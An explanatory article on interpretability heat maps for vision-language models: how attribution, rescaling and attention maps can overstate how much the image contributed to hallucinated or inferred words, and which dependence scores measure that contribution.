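# Explaining model outputs that rest on inference rather than on perceived evidence

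## Heat maps, evidence and inference

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the scores over it as a heat map, brighter where the score is higher. They first developed these methods for image classifiers, which pick a label for a picture from a fixed list. Vision-language models instead take images and text and write whole sentences, in which many words correspond to no part of the picture. It is not obvious what a heat map for such a word should look like.

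Suppose a model receives a photograph of a kettle on a counter and writes "A kitchen with a kettle and a microwave", though the photograph shows no microwave. A heat map for "kettle" should presumably be bright on the kettle. A map for "kitchen" is harder to specify, because a kitchen is a kind of room and not one of the objects in it, and a map for "and" is harder still. There is nothing to mark for "microwave". Researchers call such a word a hallucination, and there is a separate literature on hallucinated objects. Yet something led the model to write the word, possibly the counter and the kettle. Many methods will return a bright map for "microwave" anyway, because their last step rescales the scores so that the highest one always gets full brightness.

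### How the model writes a caption

Most current models have three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers, a small connector, and a language model. All three handle the input as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a patch of the image. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 small squares, then averages neighbouring squares until 256 visual tokens remain. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A heat map with one value per token is therefore coarse. In Gemma 3, each value covers a square 56 pixels wide.

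The connector converts the visual tokens into the format of the language model, which receives them in one stream with the text. As the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains, the model then predicts the next token as any language model does, except that training never requires it to predict the visual ones. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, write the quantity it computes at each step as a conditional probability:

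p(next token | image, prompt, tokens written so far)

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. It selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The kitchen example treats each word as one token, though long words often take several. When the model reaches the last word of the caption, its input is the visual tokens, the prompt and "A kitchen with a kettle and a". The photograph can influence "microwave" by two routes. The counter may raise the word's probability directly. The counter may also have led the model to write "kitchen", which then makes "microwave" likely whatever else the photograph contains. Attribution methods generally hold the earlier words fixed, so they capture only the direct route.

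### Four families of attribution

The oldest maps for these models show attention weights. Each layer of the language model contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the stream to the current one. A head computes a weight for every earlier position, and its weights sum to one. Averaging each visual token's weight across heads gives a map. The weights show how much a head read from each token, but not what the model did with the information. In *WISH*, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) also point to "attention sinks", visually irrelevant tokens on which heads concentrate weight.

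Gradient methods measure how fast a word's score would change if some quantity inside the model changed slightly. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) takes the gradient of a word's score with respect to each attention weight, keeps the part that concerns the image, and discounts heads that respond more to text. Wahba's group uses gradients to estimate the effect of attention knockout, an intervention that sets a head's weights on chosen image tokens to zero and measures how far the word's score falls. They estimate this effect because running a separate knockout for every head and word would take too long, and they build the map only from the heads with the largest estimated effect. For the word "sheep" in one caption, that meant 71 of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5, an open model that much of this research uses. Unlike an attention weight, a gradient is directly linked to the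 word, but it describes the effect of a small change, not one as large as removing a whole region.

Another approach converts the model's internal state at each image patch into words. A language model's final layer turns a list of numbers into scores over the vocabulary, and the logit lens applies the same conversion at earlier layers or other positions. Applied to the visual tokens, it gives each patch a distribution over words, and the scores for "kettle" across all the patches form a map for that word. *Revisit What You See* (2025) applied the conversion to 173,173 visual tokens from 500 photographs, and a correct object word scored highest for only 2.03% of them. This may be because training never requires a prediction at these positions. The patches can still hold information that the logit lens misses. *LatentLens* (2026) found the logit lens interpretable for fewer than a quarter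 of visual tokens in the lower layers, while its own method, which compares patches with words in context, did consistently better. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) notes that some of what a patch encodes, such as its position, is hard to express as a word. Maps can also be misleadingly strong for words that name no object. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025), known as TAM, shows a caption for which an older activation method highlighted the image more strongly for "with" and the full stop than for the objects. To correct this, TAM subtracts the estimated interference of earlier words.

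The remaining family of methods changes the image and records what happens to the output, without looking inside the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover an image with thousands of random masks and score each pixel by the average probability of the output over the masks that leave that pixel visible. In one of their examples, a classifier reports a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep. Chen and colleagues instead search for the smallest set of regions that should be enough to produce the word alone and without which the word should become improbable. A region can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. If the photograph showed two kettles, either would be enough for "kettle" and neither would be necessary, so covering one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Methods of this kind come closest to measuring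 causes, but they are slow. On LLaVA-1.5, Chen and colleagues' search took 283 seconds per explanation, compared with under two for TAM.

### How researchers test a map

Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced the two standard tests of whether a map is faithful to how the model produced the output. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their score, highest first, and plots the probability of the output. A good map produces a steep fall, and so a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a blurred or empty image and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so a good map produces a steep rise and a large area. If both tests fill the missing regions in the same way, a random ordering should get about the same area on each, so the gap between the two areas is a useful guide. For single words on LLaVA-1.5, Chen and colleagues report 0.64 for insertion and 0.20 for deletion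 with their own method. TAM got 0.39 and 0.42, no better than expected from a random order, although it did much better on newer models. The comparison somewhat favours Chen and colleagues' search method, which optimises nearly the same quantities that the tests measure.

Both tests have weaknesses. Removing pixels creates new shapes, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region restored on a plain background for a balloon. A more serious problem for vision-language models is that the text alone may be enough to support the answer. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, took questions such as "Is there a tennis racket?" and used a box that a person had drawn around the object as the map. In the cases they show, the deletion curve stayed nearly flat. If the text alone makes the model certain, every map, even a random one, gets the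 worst possible deletion score and a perfect insertion score. The curve for "microwave" after "A kitchen with a kettle and a" might well be flat for this reason. Such a curve would be rather good evidence that the model inferred the word from the text, though poor evidence about the quality of the map.

The other common test compares the map with human annotation. In the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls on the named object, and accuracy is the share of hits. The game takes little effort to run and is easy to understand, but large central objects make it easy to win. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on one standard photograph collection and 27.7% on one with more crowded images. The game also measures whether a map looks sensible to a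 person, not whether it is faithful to the model. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier labels a picture "car" partly because of the road, so a map that correctly marks the road loses points.

The pointing game has no right answer for some words, such as "and", or "microwave" when the photograph doesn't contain one, because nobody can draw a box around what they refer to. Zhang and colleagues ran it only on objects present in the image, so the score excludes these words. A method can therefore rank first even if its maps for them are meaningless.

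### Location, cause and justification

Readers tend to assume that a heat map shows where the model looked, what caused the word, and what justifies it. For "kettle", the same patch of the photograph may be all three, which is probably why the assumption does little harm with simple objects.

"Where the model looked" usually means where its attention weights were high, but those weights are a weak guide to what caused the answer. *AnswerMap* (2026) compared heat maps by covering the eighth of the image that each map marked brightest and repeating a question that the model had answered correctly. For questions about text in pictures, covering the high-attention region changed 19% of the answers, compared with 8% for a random region and 53% for the region marked by the paper's own masking-style method. For more general questions, covering the high-attention region changed 3% of the answers,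 no better than a random region (4.5%). Attention is not irrelevant, however. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) masked the most attended 30% of patches, and accuracy fell by 8 points in one model and 11 in another. This is a modest fall given how much more of the picture was masked.

The parts of an image that influence a model's output can also lie outside the named object. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, corrupted an image with noise, restored the internal state of one patch at a time, and measured how much of the model's original score returned. In CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image, the correlation between a patch's effect and its overlap with the object was 0.062. In six larger models it ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09. These correlations need careful interpretation because a small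 patch wholly inside a large box still has a low overlap score, though some influential patches lay entirely outside the box. Studies that remove all of an object's tokens together support the more conventional view that the object's own region matters most. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), replacing those tokens with an average token damaged identification of the object more than replacing a similar number of other tokens. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also places the essential information within the object's boundaries. Most likely, an object's region as a whole carries most of the information about it, but the effect of any single patch is a poor guide to where the object is.

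Justification is a separate matter because it concerns whether the picture gives good reason to believe that the word is true. If the counter caused the model to write "microwave", a map that marks the counter accurately shows the cause, but the counter is not a good reason to believe that there is a microwave. Mann and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.001) between how fragmented the attention was and whether the answer was correct over 3,090 examples, contrary to the common intuition that a sharply focused attention map signals a trustworthy answer.

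### Perceived evidence, language priors and inference

Perceived evidence is input content that supports an output and that the model used to produce it. Two checks can test whether an image region is perceived evidence for a word. Covering the region should lower the word's probability by more than covering a random region of the same size, and a person who examines the region should agree that it supports the word. The kettle would normally pass both checks for "kettle", while the counter might pass the first for "microwave" but would fail the second.

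The language prior is the probability a model gives a word based on its training and the text so far, without the image. To estimate it, researchers can run the model on the same prompt and the same earlier words without the photograph. If "microwave" is nearly as probable as before, the photograph contributed little at that step. Chen and colleagues caution that a single before-and-after comparison can mislead, because a word's probability may rise and then fall as parts of the image return. Researchers have therefore proposed dependence scores, which measure how much a word relies on the image.

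Inference means reaching an output by adding something the input does not show, such as a learned association or background knowledge. A sign of inference is that the evidence that makes a word probable differs from what the word describes. For example, if "kitchen" becomes improbable once the kettle and counter are covered, the output depends on those objects, but neither is a kitchen. Inference overlaps with the language prior but is not identical to it, because inference can start from the image as well as from the text.

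Knowing whether an output rests on inference or on perceived evidence does not settle whether it is true. In a photograph of adults with a child, Zhang and colleagues found that their classifier's map for "father" fell mostly on the child. No pixel shows that a man is a father, and the classifier had apparently learned that fathers tend to appear with children. The inference is correct if the man is the father. Perception can also fail. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported a snowboard in one photograph, and Chen and colleagues traced the error to a surfboard that the model had misidentified. A casual viewer would probably find the snowboard map more convincing than the father map, since it falls on a board.

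## Why a heat map appears even when the image contributed little

The earlier caption, "A kitchen with a kettle and a microwave", can illustrate this with a hypothetical photograph of only four patches. An attribution method scores the patches 3.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for "kettle". For "microwave", which the photograph does not show, every score is one thirtieth as large, so by this measure the photograph contributed one thirtieth as much to that word. The two finished heat maps are nevertheless identical.

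The cause is min-max rescaling, the usual last step before drawing. It subtracts the lowest score from every score, then divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. For "kettle", the second patch becomes (0.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 0.14. The calculation for "microwave" also gives 0.14, because the factor of one thirtieth cancels.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Total |
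|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kettle", raw scores | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| "microwave", raw scores | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.137 |
| Either word after min-max rescaling | 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0 | |
| "kettle", both words divided by 3.0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | |
| "microwave", both words divided by 3.0 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 | |

### Rescaling and its alternatives

Raw scores have no fixed range, so they must be rescaled for display on a screen. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that maps can't be compared across images without a fixed range. But rescaling each map separately supplies the range without making the maps comparable. DEX-AR and WISH, the gradient methods described earlier, both rescale every word's map separately. The standard tests don't discourage this, since discarding the total doesn't lower a method's score on insertion, deletion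 or the pointing game.

The simplest alternative is a shared scale. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends dividing by the highest score in a whole set of maps, since maps scaled one by one look equally strong even when their magnitudes differ drastically. The last two rows of the table use a shared scale for the kitchen caption, and the map for "microwave" is almost blank. However, a shared scale also hides faint but genuine patterns. It also assumes that a score of 3.0 means the same thing for both words, which is reasonable if the scores are changes in probability but less obvious if they are gradients. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps concepts such as a texture or an object part, instead estimates the limits of the scale for each concept from images that contain it and from random images.

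Another partial remedy was introduced to fix a numerical problem. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) found that the raw scores from Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method for image classifiers, were so close to zero that the division became unreliable, so it adds a small constant to the denominator. Any map whose scores span less than that constant then peaks below half brightness. With a constant of 0.1, the map for "kettle" would peak at 0.97 and the one for "microwave" at 0.48, which would preserve some of the difference in size between their scores.

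Rescaling can also hide strong evidence. If a patch of blank wall scored 30, the kettle's patch would fall from full brightness to 0.09. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that such outliers can make everything else in a map look about equally important.

It may seem contrived that the scores for "microwave" have exactly the same pattern as those for "kettle". Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, give a reason to expect something close to it. They studied models such as CLIP, which represent a word as a list of numbers, or vector. Related words have similar vectors. If a map depends linearly on the word's vector, then the map for an absent object B contains a copy of the map for a present object A:

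map for B = cos θ × map for A + remainder

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors, and its cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Across all pairs of 1,000 class names in CLIP, the cosine averaged 0.59 and never reached zero. With one method, a map for the correct class name scored 80.4 out of 100 for picking out the object's pixels, and a map for an absent class scored 78.7 on the same object. With another method, the scores were further apart, at 82.5 and 68.0.

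The linear account is only approximate, because several of the methods include nonlinear steps. Similarity between class names also correlated only weakly (0.18 to 0.35) with how strongly maps lit up for absent classes, and these models do not write captions. Still, if a model represents "kettle" and "microwave" similarly, its map for "microwave" could plausibly be a faint copy of its map for "kettle", which rescaling would then bring to full brightness.

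### Attention shares

Attention maps can lose the image's total weight at an earlier step. A head's weights sum to one across the text and image together. Suppose that when the model writes "kettle", a head gives the four patches 0.28, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, and gives the text the remaining 0.60. For "microwave", it gives the patches 0.014, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, and the text 0.98. Researchers often divide each patch's weight by the image's total before drawing the map, so the patches get 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for both words.

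The share that this division removes can be very large. *MINT* (2025) tracked where a vision-language model's attention went while it generated text. Most of it went to the image in the first layer and to the question in the second. From the third layer onwards, the image received almost none. A map from one of those later layers shows how that tiny share is spread over the picture. The small share does not prove that the image was unimportant, since earlier layers may already have copied visual information into the text positions. The map does not show which is the case.

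Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured in ten models each token's share of the question's attention and each image token's share of the attention within the image. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, one text token acted as an attention sink and took 57% of the question's attention. Seven of the ten models also had sinks among their image tokens. These sinks lay outside the object the question was about, yet held between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image. *See What You Are Told* (2025) had already reported that such tokens contribute nothing to the output despite their high weights.

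To explain them, the 2026 study looked at keys, the vectors that determine how much attention each token attracts. The keys of the image sinks pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the text sink. When the researchers removed the component in that direction, the attention went back to the text sink rather than spreading over the picture. In the four models with image sinks whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt, accuracy changed by at most three points, but the maps changed much more. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the most attended image token never fell on the right object before the edit and did so in 47% of images afterward. The map looked more convincing only because the image sinks had lost attention. The object had gained none, and the image as a whole received less than before.

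When the researchers used the edited maps to choose a region to enlarge, the crop missed the target 10% of the time, compared with 78% for the raw maps. So attention shares within the image can be a good guide to where the relevant object is, even though they don't measure how much the image mattered. The Gemma 4 models were an exception to the rest of the account. Most of their layers attend only to nearby tokens and often cannot reach the text sink, so image tokens take over its role. These models do use these image sinks, and removing them changed the output.

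### Completeness, negative scores and baselines

Integrated gradients is a method built so that its scores have a meaningful total. It compares the image x with a baseline b, such as an all-black picture, that stands for the absence of information. The method moves from the baseline to the image in small steps, blending one into the other, and at each step measures how fast the output f changes with each pixel. The score of pixel j is

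score of j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the path from b to x

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the change in output from baseline to image. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls this property completeness and defines it more generally, so that the baseline can also be an average over many examples.

The problem comes from rescaling the scores rather than from completeness. Completeness obliges the method to distribute a total over the pixels, but that total can be close to zero. Suppose "microwave" has a probability of 0.62 with the photograph and 0.60 with a black image in its place. Its scores must then add up to 0.02. If "kettle" goes from 0.05 to 0.70, its scores must add up to 0.65. The method measures this difference correctly, but rescaling then discards it. In a footnote to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo,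 Gilmer and colleagues (2018) mention that normalising a map ignores completeness, and contend that this will not affect how people perceive the picture. That is fair for someone looking at a single map, but less so for someone comparing two words, since the total may be the main thing that differs between them.

However, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so parts of a photograph can push the model in opposite directions and still give a total near zero because large scores cancel. The four patches might score 0.30, 0.12, −0.15 and −0.25 for "microwave", perhaps because the kettle and counter make the word more likely while the empty space where a microwave would stand makes it less likely. These scores also add up to 0.02. Many methods set negative scores to zero before drawing the map, which leaves a total of 0.42, twenty-one times the true change. The map then shows one bright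 patch and one moderately bright patch, with no sign that the other two counted against the word. Using a second colour for negative scores would avoid this.

The total also depends on the baseline. If the researcher replaced the black image with a photograph of a beach, "microwave" might have a probability of only 0.35, and the total would rise from 0.02 to 0.27. Both totals are correct, but the first compares the kitchen with no picture and the second compares it with a picture that contradicts the caption. The formula also gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals the baseline, so with a black baseline, a perfectly black kettle would get no credit for the word "kettle". A total is only meaningful together with its baseline, and the same is true of dependence scores.

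### Whether maps depend on the model at all

A map might also mostly reflect the picture, whatever the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways on image classifiers. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that still looks the same cannot explain what the trained network learned. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could do no better than chance on new images, so its maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

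Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its scores were scrambled almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but when they drew only the size of each score, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were random. This is probably because of the factor (xⱼ − bⱼ) in the formula, which makes the picture visible in the map even when the gradients are noise.

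Later work narrowed these conclusions without overturning them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) computed integrated gradients and related methods without that factor, and found that every method that leaves gradients unmodified during backpropagation responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the original results were partly due to the choice of tasks. If a photograph contains one central object, a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. On new tasks with several objects, where only one determined the label, Guided Backprop and plain gradients both passed. The paper accepts that an explanation should depend on the model, but finds no reason in these tests to prefer either method. Researchers still use the tests. *Disentangling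 Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied the random-weights test to its own maps, which changed as they should.

The map for "microwave" in the kitchen caption could pass these tests by changing completely when the weights change, yet still not show that the photograph raised the word's probability by only 0.02. Rank correlation, one of the main measures of similarity in these tests, ignores the overall size of the scores.

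### What the scores can and cannot establish

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit for methods that are both complete and linear. Linear means that if the model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that compares an input with a range of other examples.

Suppose someone uses a score to decide between two hypotheses about the model near a particular input, for example that slightly brightening one pixel would raise the output or that it would lower it. According to the theorem, no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off between the two kinds of error than random guessing.

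With a single feature, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(b). Two models can have the same values at x and b, and so the same score, even if one's output is rising at x and the other's is falling. With many features, the proof similarly keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it further away until the score takes any desired value.

This requires two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must put some weight outside that neighbourhood, as a black image normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include the altered versions, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. The guarantee also has to hold for the worst model in the class, and a trained network might be far from the worst. In tests on eight datasets, integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to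 random guessing on real networks. On images, simpler methods did no better. I would not put much weight on the image result, because the experiments treated single pixels as features, and one pixel seldom has much effect.

The total, f(x) − f(b), still shows whether the photograph as a whole made "microwave" more likely than a black image would. But the theorem means that an individual score, such as 0.12 on the counter, cannot be relied on to predict what a small change to the counter would do. For questions of that kind, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, as the masking methods do.

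*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result about rankings. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay stable from one model to the next, and put every pair of features in order. Averaging over many models restores stability but produces ties. Kettles and kitchen counters tend to appear together, so two similar models might well write "kitchen" for different reasons, and the map from one may not explain the other's output.

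### What readers take from maps

The harm from a misleading map depends on what people conclude from it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each picture, and varied how often the word matched the object. They then tested the classifiers on pictures without words to find out whether each one relied more on the object or on the word. Finally, they showed 50 people maps from integrated gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an image, and asked how important the object and the word had each been to the classifier.

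The maps conveyed which of the two sources was more important only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. People were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not. The study was small and used artificial images, but its question is unusually relevant here because participants had to judge how much each source contributed, and a map on which both are visibly lit is poorly suited to that.

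A recent study by Bilgiç and colleagues was more encouraging about a different question. They showed maps to 200 people and asked which of two objects the model was focusing on, with "None of them" as a third option. Some maps came from standard methods, and others from corrected versions that first removed what the word's vector shared with related words. The corrected maps raised accuracy, confidence and trust, so better maps evidently help people tell which object a map is about, including when the answer is neither. The result is not directly comparable with the 52%, because participants had three options and were identifying an object rather than weighing two influences. The study compared confidence between kinds of map, so it leaves open whether people were less confident when they were wrong.

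*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports the most favourable result. Its model produces heat maps as part of answering questions about documents. Participants reliably distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, and could often recover the right answer from the highlighted regions alone. They also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong. But documents are an easy case, because the answer is usually printed on the page and a reader can check whether the highlighted text contains it. A reader can't confirm that a kitchen has a microwave in the same way if the heat map highlights only the counter.

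A map that carries no information about the model can be worse than no map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. One group saw explanations of the classifier, another saw no explanations, and a third saw maps of whatever was visually striking in each picture, regardless of the classifier. When the classifier had to tell huskies from wolves, people who saw these unrelated maps were worse at predicting its decisions than people who saw no maps.

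Adding written commentary to a heat map may make people more comfortable without making their understanding more accurate. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation graphics, including heat maps, with and without commentary written by a multimodal language model. On five-point scales, the commentary raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26, and those with the least experience of such graphics gained most. The study did not measure whether they understood the system correctly. The language model wrote its commentary from the finished graphic and some background about the source. If it were given a rescaled map for "microwave" without a figure for the total, it could easily write a fluent account of the evidence on the counter even if the image had contributed little.

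## Measuring how much of a word came from the image

Rescaling removes the size of the image's contribution from a heat map, so that size needs a number of its own. The simplest dependence score is the logarithm of the ratio between the word's probability with the photograph and its language prior, the probability without it:

log ratio = log [ p(word | image, prompt, earlier words) ÷ p(word | prompt, earlier words) ]

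If "kettle" has a probability of 0.60 with the photograph and 0.01 without it, the ratio is 60 and the score, its natural logarithm, is 4.1. If "microwave" has a probability of 0.39 with the photograph and 0.34 without it, the score is 0.137. These scores match the totals in the earlier table of patch scores, so printing them beside the two identical heat maps would restore the difference in size that the rescaling removed. A score of zero means the photograph made no difference, and a negative score means it made the word less likely.

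The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their log ratios add, and a three-token word gets the sum of its three token scores. One drawback is that the ratio ignores how likely the word was to begin with. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.006 also scores 4.1, although the model would almost never write the word. In *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026) divide the difference between the two probabilities by the larger one. Their score has the same drawback but stays between −1 and 1. "Kettle" would get 0.98 and "microwave" 0.13, which falls in the range (−0.25 to 0.25) that they treat as unaffected by the image.

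### Comparing every possible next word

The log ratio covers only the word that the model wrote. Some recent training methods compare the probabilities of every word it might have written. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) use the Kullback-Leibler divergence in *Not All Tokens See Equally*. This is the average log ratio over the vocabulary, weighted by each word's probability with the image. Suppose that when the model writes "microwave", the photograph also raises the probability of "toaster" from 0.02 to 0.35, while the combined probability of all words except these two falls from 0.64 to 0.26. If those remaining words are counted as one, the divergence is 0.82, six times the log ratio for "microwave". The photograph affected the choice, but mostly by making "toaster" more likely.

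*MIRL* (2026) subtracts the model's uncertainty with the image from its uncertainty without it. For a single picture, this score can miss a complete change of answer. If a model is certain that a banana is yellow before it receives the picture and equally certain that it is green afterwards, its uncertainty has not changed, so the score is zero.

Ye and colleagues applied their divergence to a small Qwen2.5-VL model's written solutions to mathematics problems with diagrams. Most tokens scored very low and a few scored high. Numbers, geometric terms, verbs and adjectives scored higher on average than less informative words. They then rescaled the scores within each response so that the highest became 1, and used the results to divide training credit among the tokens. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) also normalises its scores,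 which come from a related divergence, across each answer. Normalising is reasonable for comparing words within one response. But a normalised score printed beside a heat map would not show how much a word depended on the image, because even a response that barely depended on the image would contain a word with a high score.

### Restoring the image region by region

Chen and colleagues distrust before-and-after comparisons like the log ratio, because a word's probability can rise and then fall as regions of the image are restored, ending close to where it began. They argue that if a word had nothing to do with the image, its probability should stay stable however the image changes.

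The search method EAGLE first divides the image into up to 64 irregular regions that follow its colours and edges. It gives any set of regions two scores. The insight score is the probability of the word when only those regions are visible, so it measures whether they are sufficient. The necessity score is one minus the probability of the word when only those regions are missing. EAGLE starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the sum of the two scores. This greedy search avoids testing every combination, but it may miss the best set. It still evaluates 2,080 sets when there are 64 regions.

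The search puts the regions in order, and the influence score uses that order. It restores the regions one at a time, records the word's probability after each, and adds up how far each value lies above the lowest one:

influence = sum over steps r of [ p(word after r regions) − lowest p(word) at any step ]

The table applies this to the kitchen photograph, again with only four patches. The last column uses a different formula, which adds up how far each value lies below the highest one. This formula appears in Chen and colleagues' supplementary algorithm.

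| | No patches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Influence | Supplementary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "microwave" | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| "kettle", spread over two patches | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| "kettle", all in one patch | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the counter and kettle make "microwave" more likely, and the empty space where a microwave would stand makes it less likely. The log ratio reflects only the small net effect. The influence score for "microwave" is half that for "kettle" in the second row, which seems to better reflect how much the photograph mattered. However, the search restores the most favourable patches first, and the model never had to caption those partial images.

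The third row shows a weakness in the formula. The sum and the minimum both start after the first region, so the jump from 0.01 to 0.60 does not count. With 64 small regions this may seldom matter, since one region rarely contains a whole object, but a small object could still get a misleadingly low score. The supplementary version changes the scores, giving the highest ones to words whose probability rises late. In this example it puts "microwave" above "kettle". Both versions give zero for a flat curve, so they agree at least on words that the image does not affect.

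Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE on captions of everyday photographs. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Words explained | EAGLE, insertion | EAGLE, deletion | Best rival, insertion | Best rival, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Image-sensitive words only | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
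| Single object words | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

EAGLE was better in every row, though these tests favour its search. The deletion score for whole captions is probably high because many words remain likely without the image. The researchers selected the image-sensitive words by masking the whole image and keeping those whose scores changed by more than 0.2, the kind of two-point comparison they criticise. They also told the models to write one short factual sentence and leave out anything not clearly visible, so these captions may depend on the image more than most captions do.

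Using only one of the two scores made the results worse. Without the necessity score, deletion rose from 0.46 to 0.53, and without the insight score, insertion fell from 0.70 to 0.62. However, these tests only evaluate the ranking of the regions, not the influence score itself.

EAGLE took 436 seconds to explain one caption on this model, compared with 63 and 22 seconds for two gradient-based methods. On a model from the InternVL family, it took more than 13 minutes. However, it needs only 18 gigabytes of memory, compared with 97 for the slower gradient-based method. The log ratio needs only two runs of the model, so it is far more practical for explaining every word of a long answer.

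### Dividing the credit between image and text

A word can depend on the image and the text together. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint result among several players by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. With only two players, the image and the text, the calculation is exact and short. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use it within VTRACE, their method for tracing answers through written reasoning. They measure how far the log-probability of the output falls without the image, without the text and without both:

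image's contribution = ½ × (loss without image + loss without both − loss without text)

text's contribution = ½ × (loss without text + loss without both − loss without image)

Suppose the losses for "microwave" are 0.14 without the image, 2.0 without the text (the prompt and the caption so far) and 2.3 without either. Removing the image first adds a loss of 0.14, and removing it after the text adds 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.30, so the image's average contribution is 0.22. The same calculation gives 2.08 for the text. The two add up to 2.30, so the image's share is about 10%.

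This split improves on the log ratio most clearly when the image and the text duplicate each other. If the prompt is "Describe the kettle on the counter", either the prompt or the photograph alone might make "kettle" likely. The loss might be 0.05 without the image, 0.05 without the text and 3.0 without both. The log ratio for the image would be only 0.05, whereas the Shapley split would give each side 1.5. The image's 1.5 means that the photograph could have replaced the text, not that the model would have written a different word without the photograph.

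A percentage doesn't show the total, so 10% of 2.30 looks the same as 10% of 0.023. It also makes little sense when the image's contribution is negative, as it can be if the image counts against the word. Yuan and colleagues use the percentages to put image and text scores on a common scale, but keep the original scores if either contribution is zero or negative. In their tests, this step slightly improved a joint ranking of image and text tokens, from 0.602 to 0.610 on insertion and from 0.200 to 0.187 on deletion.

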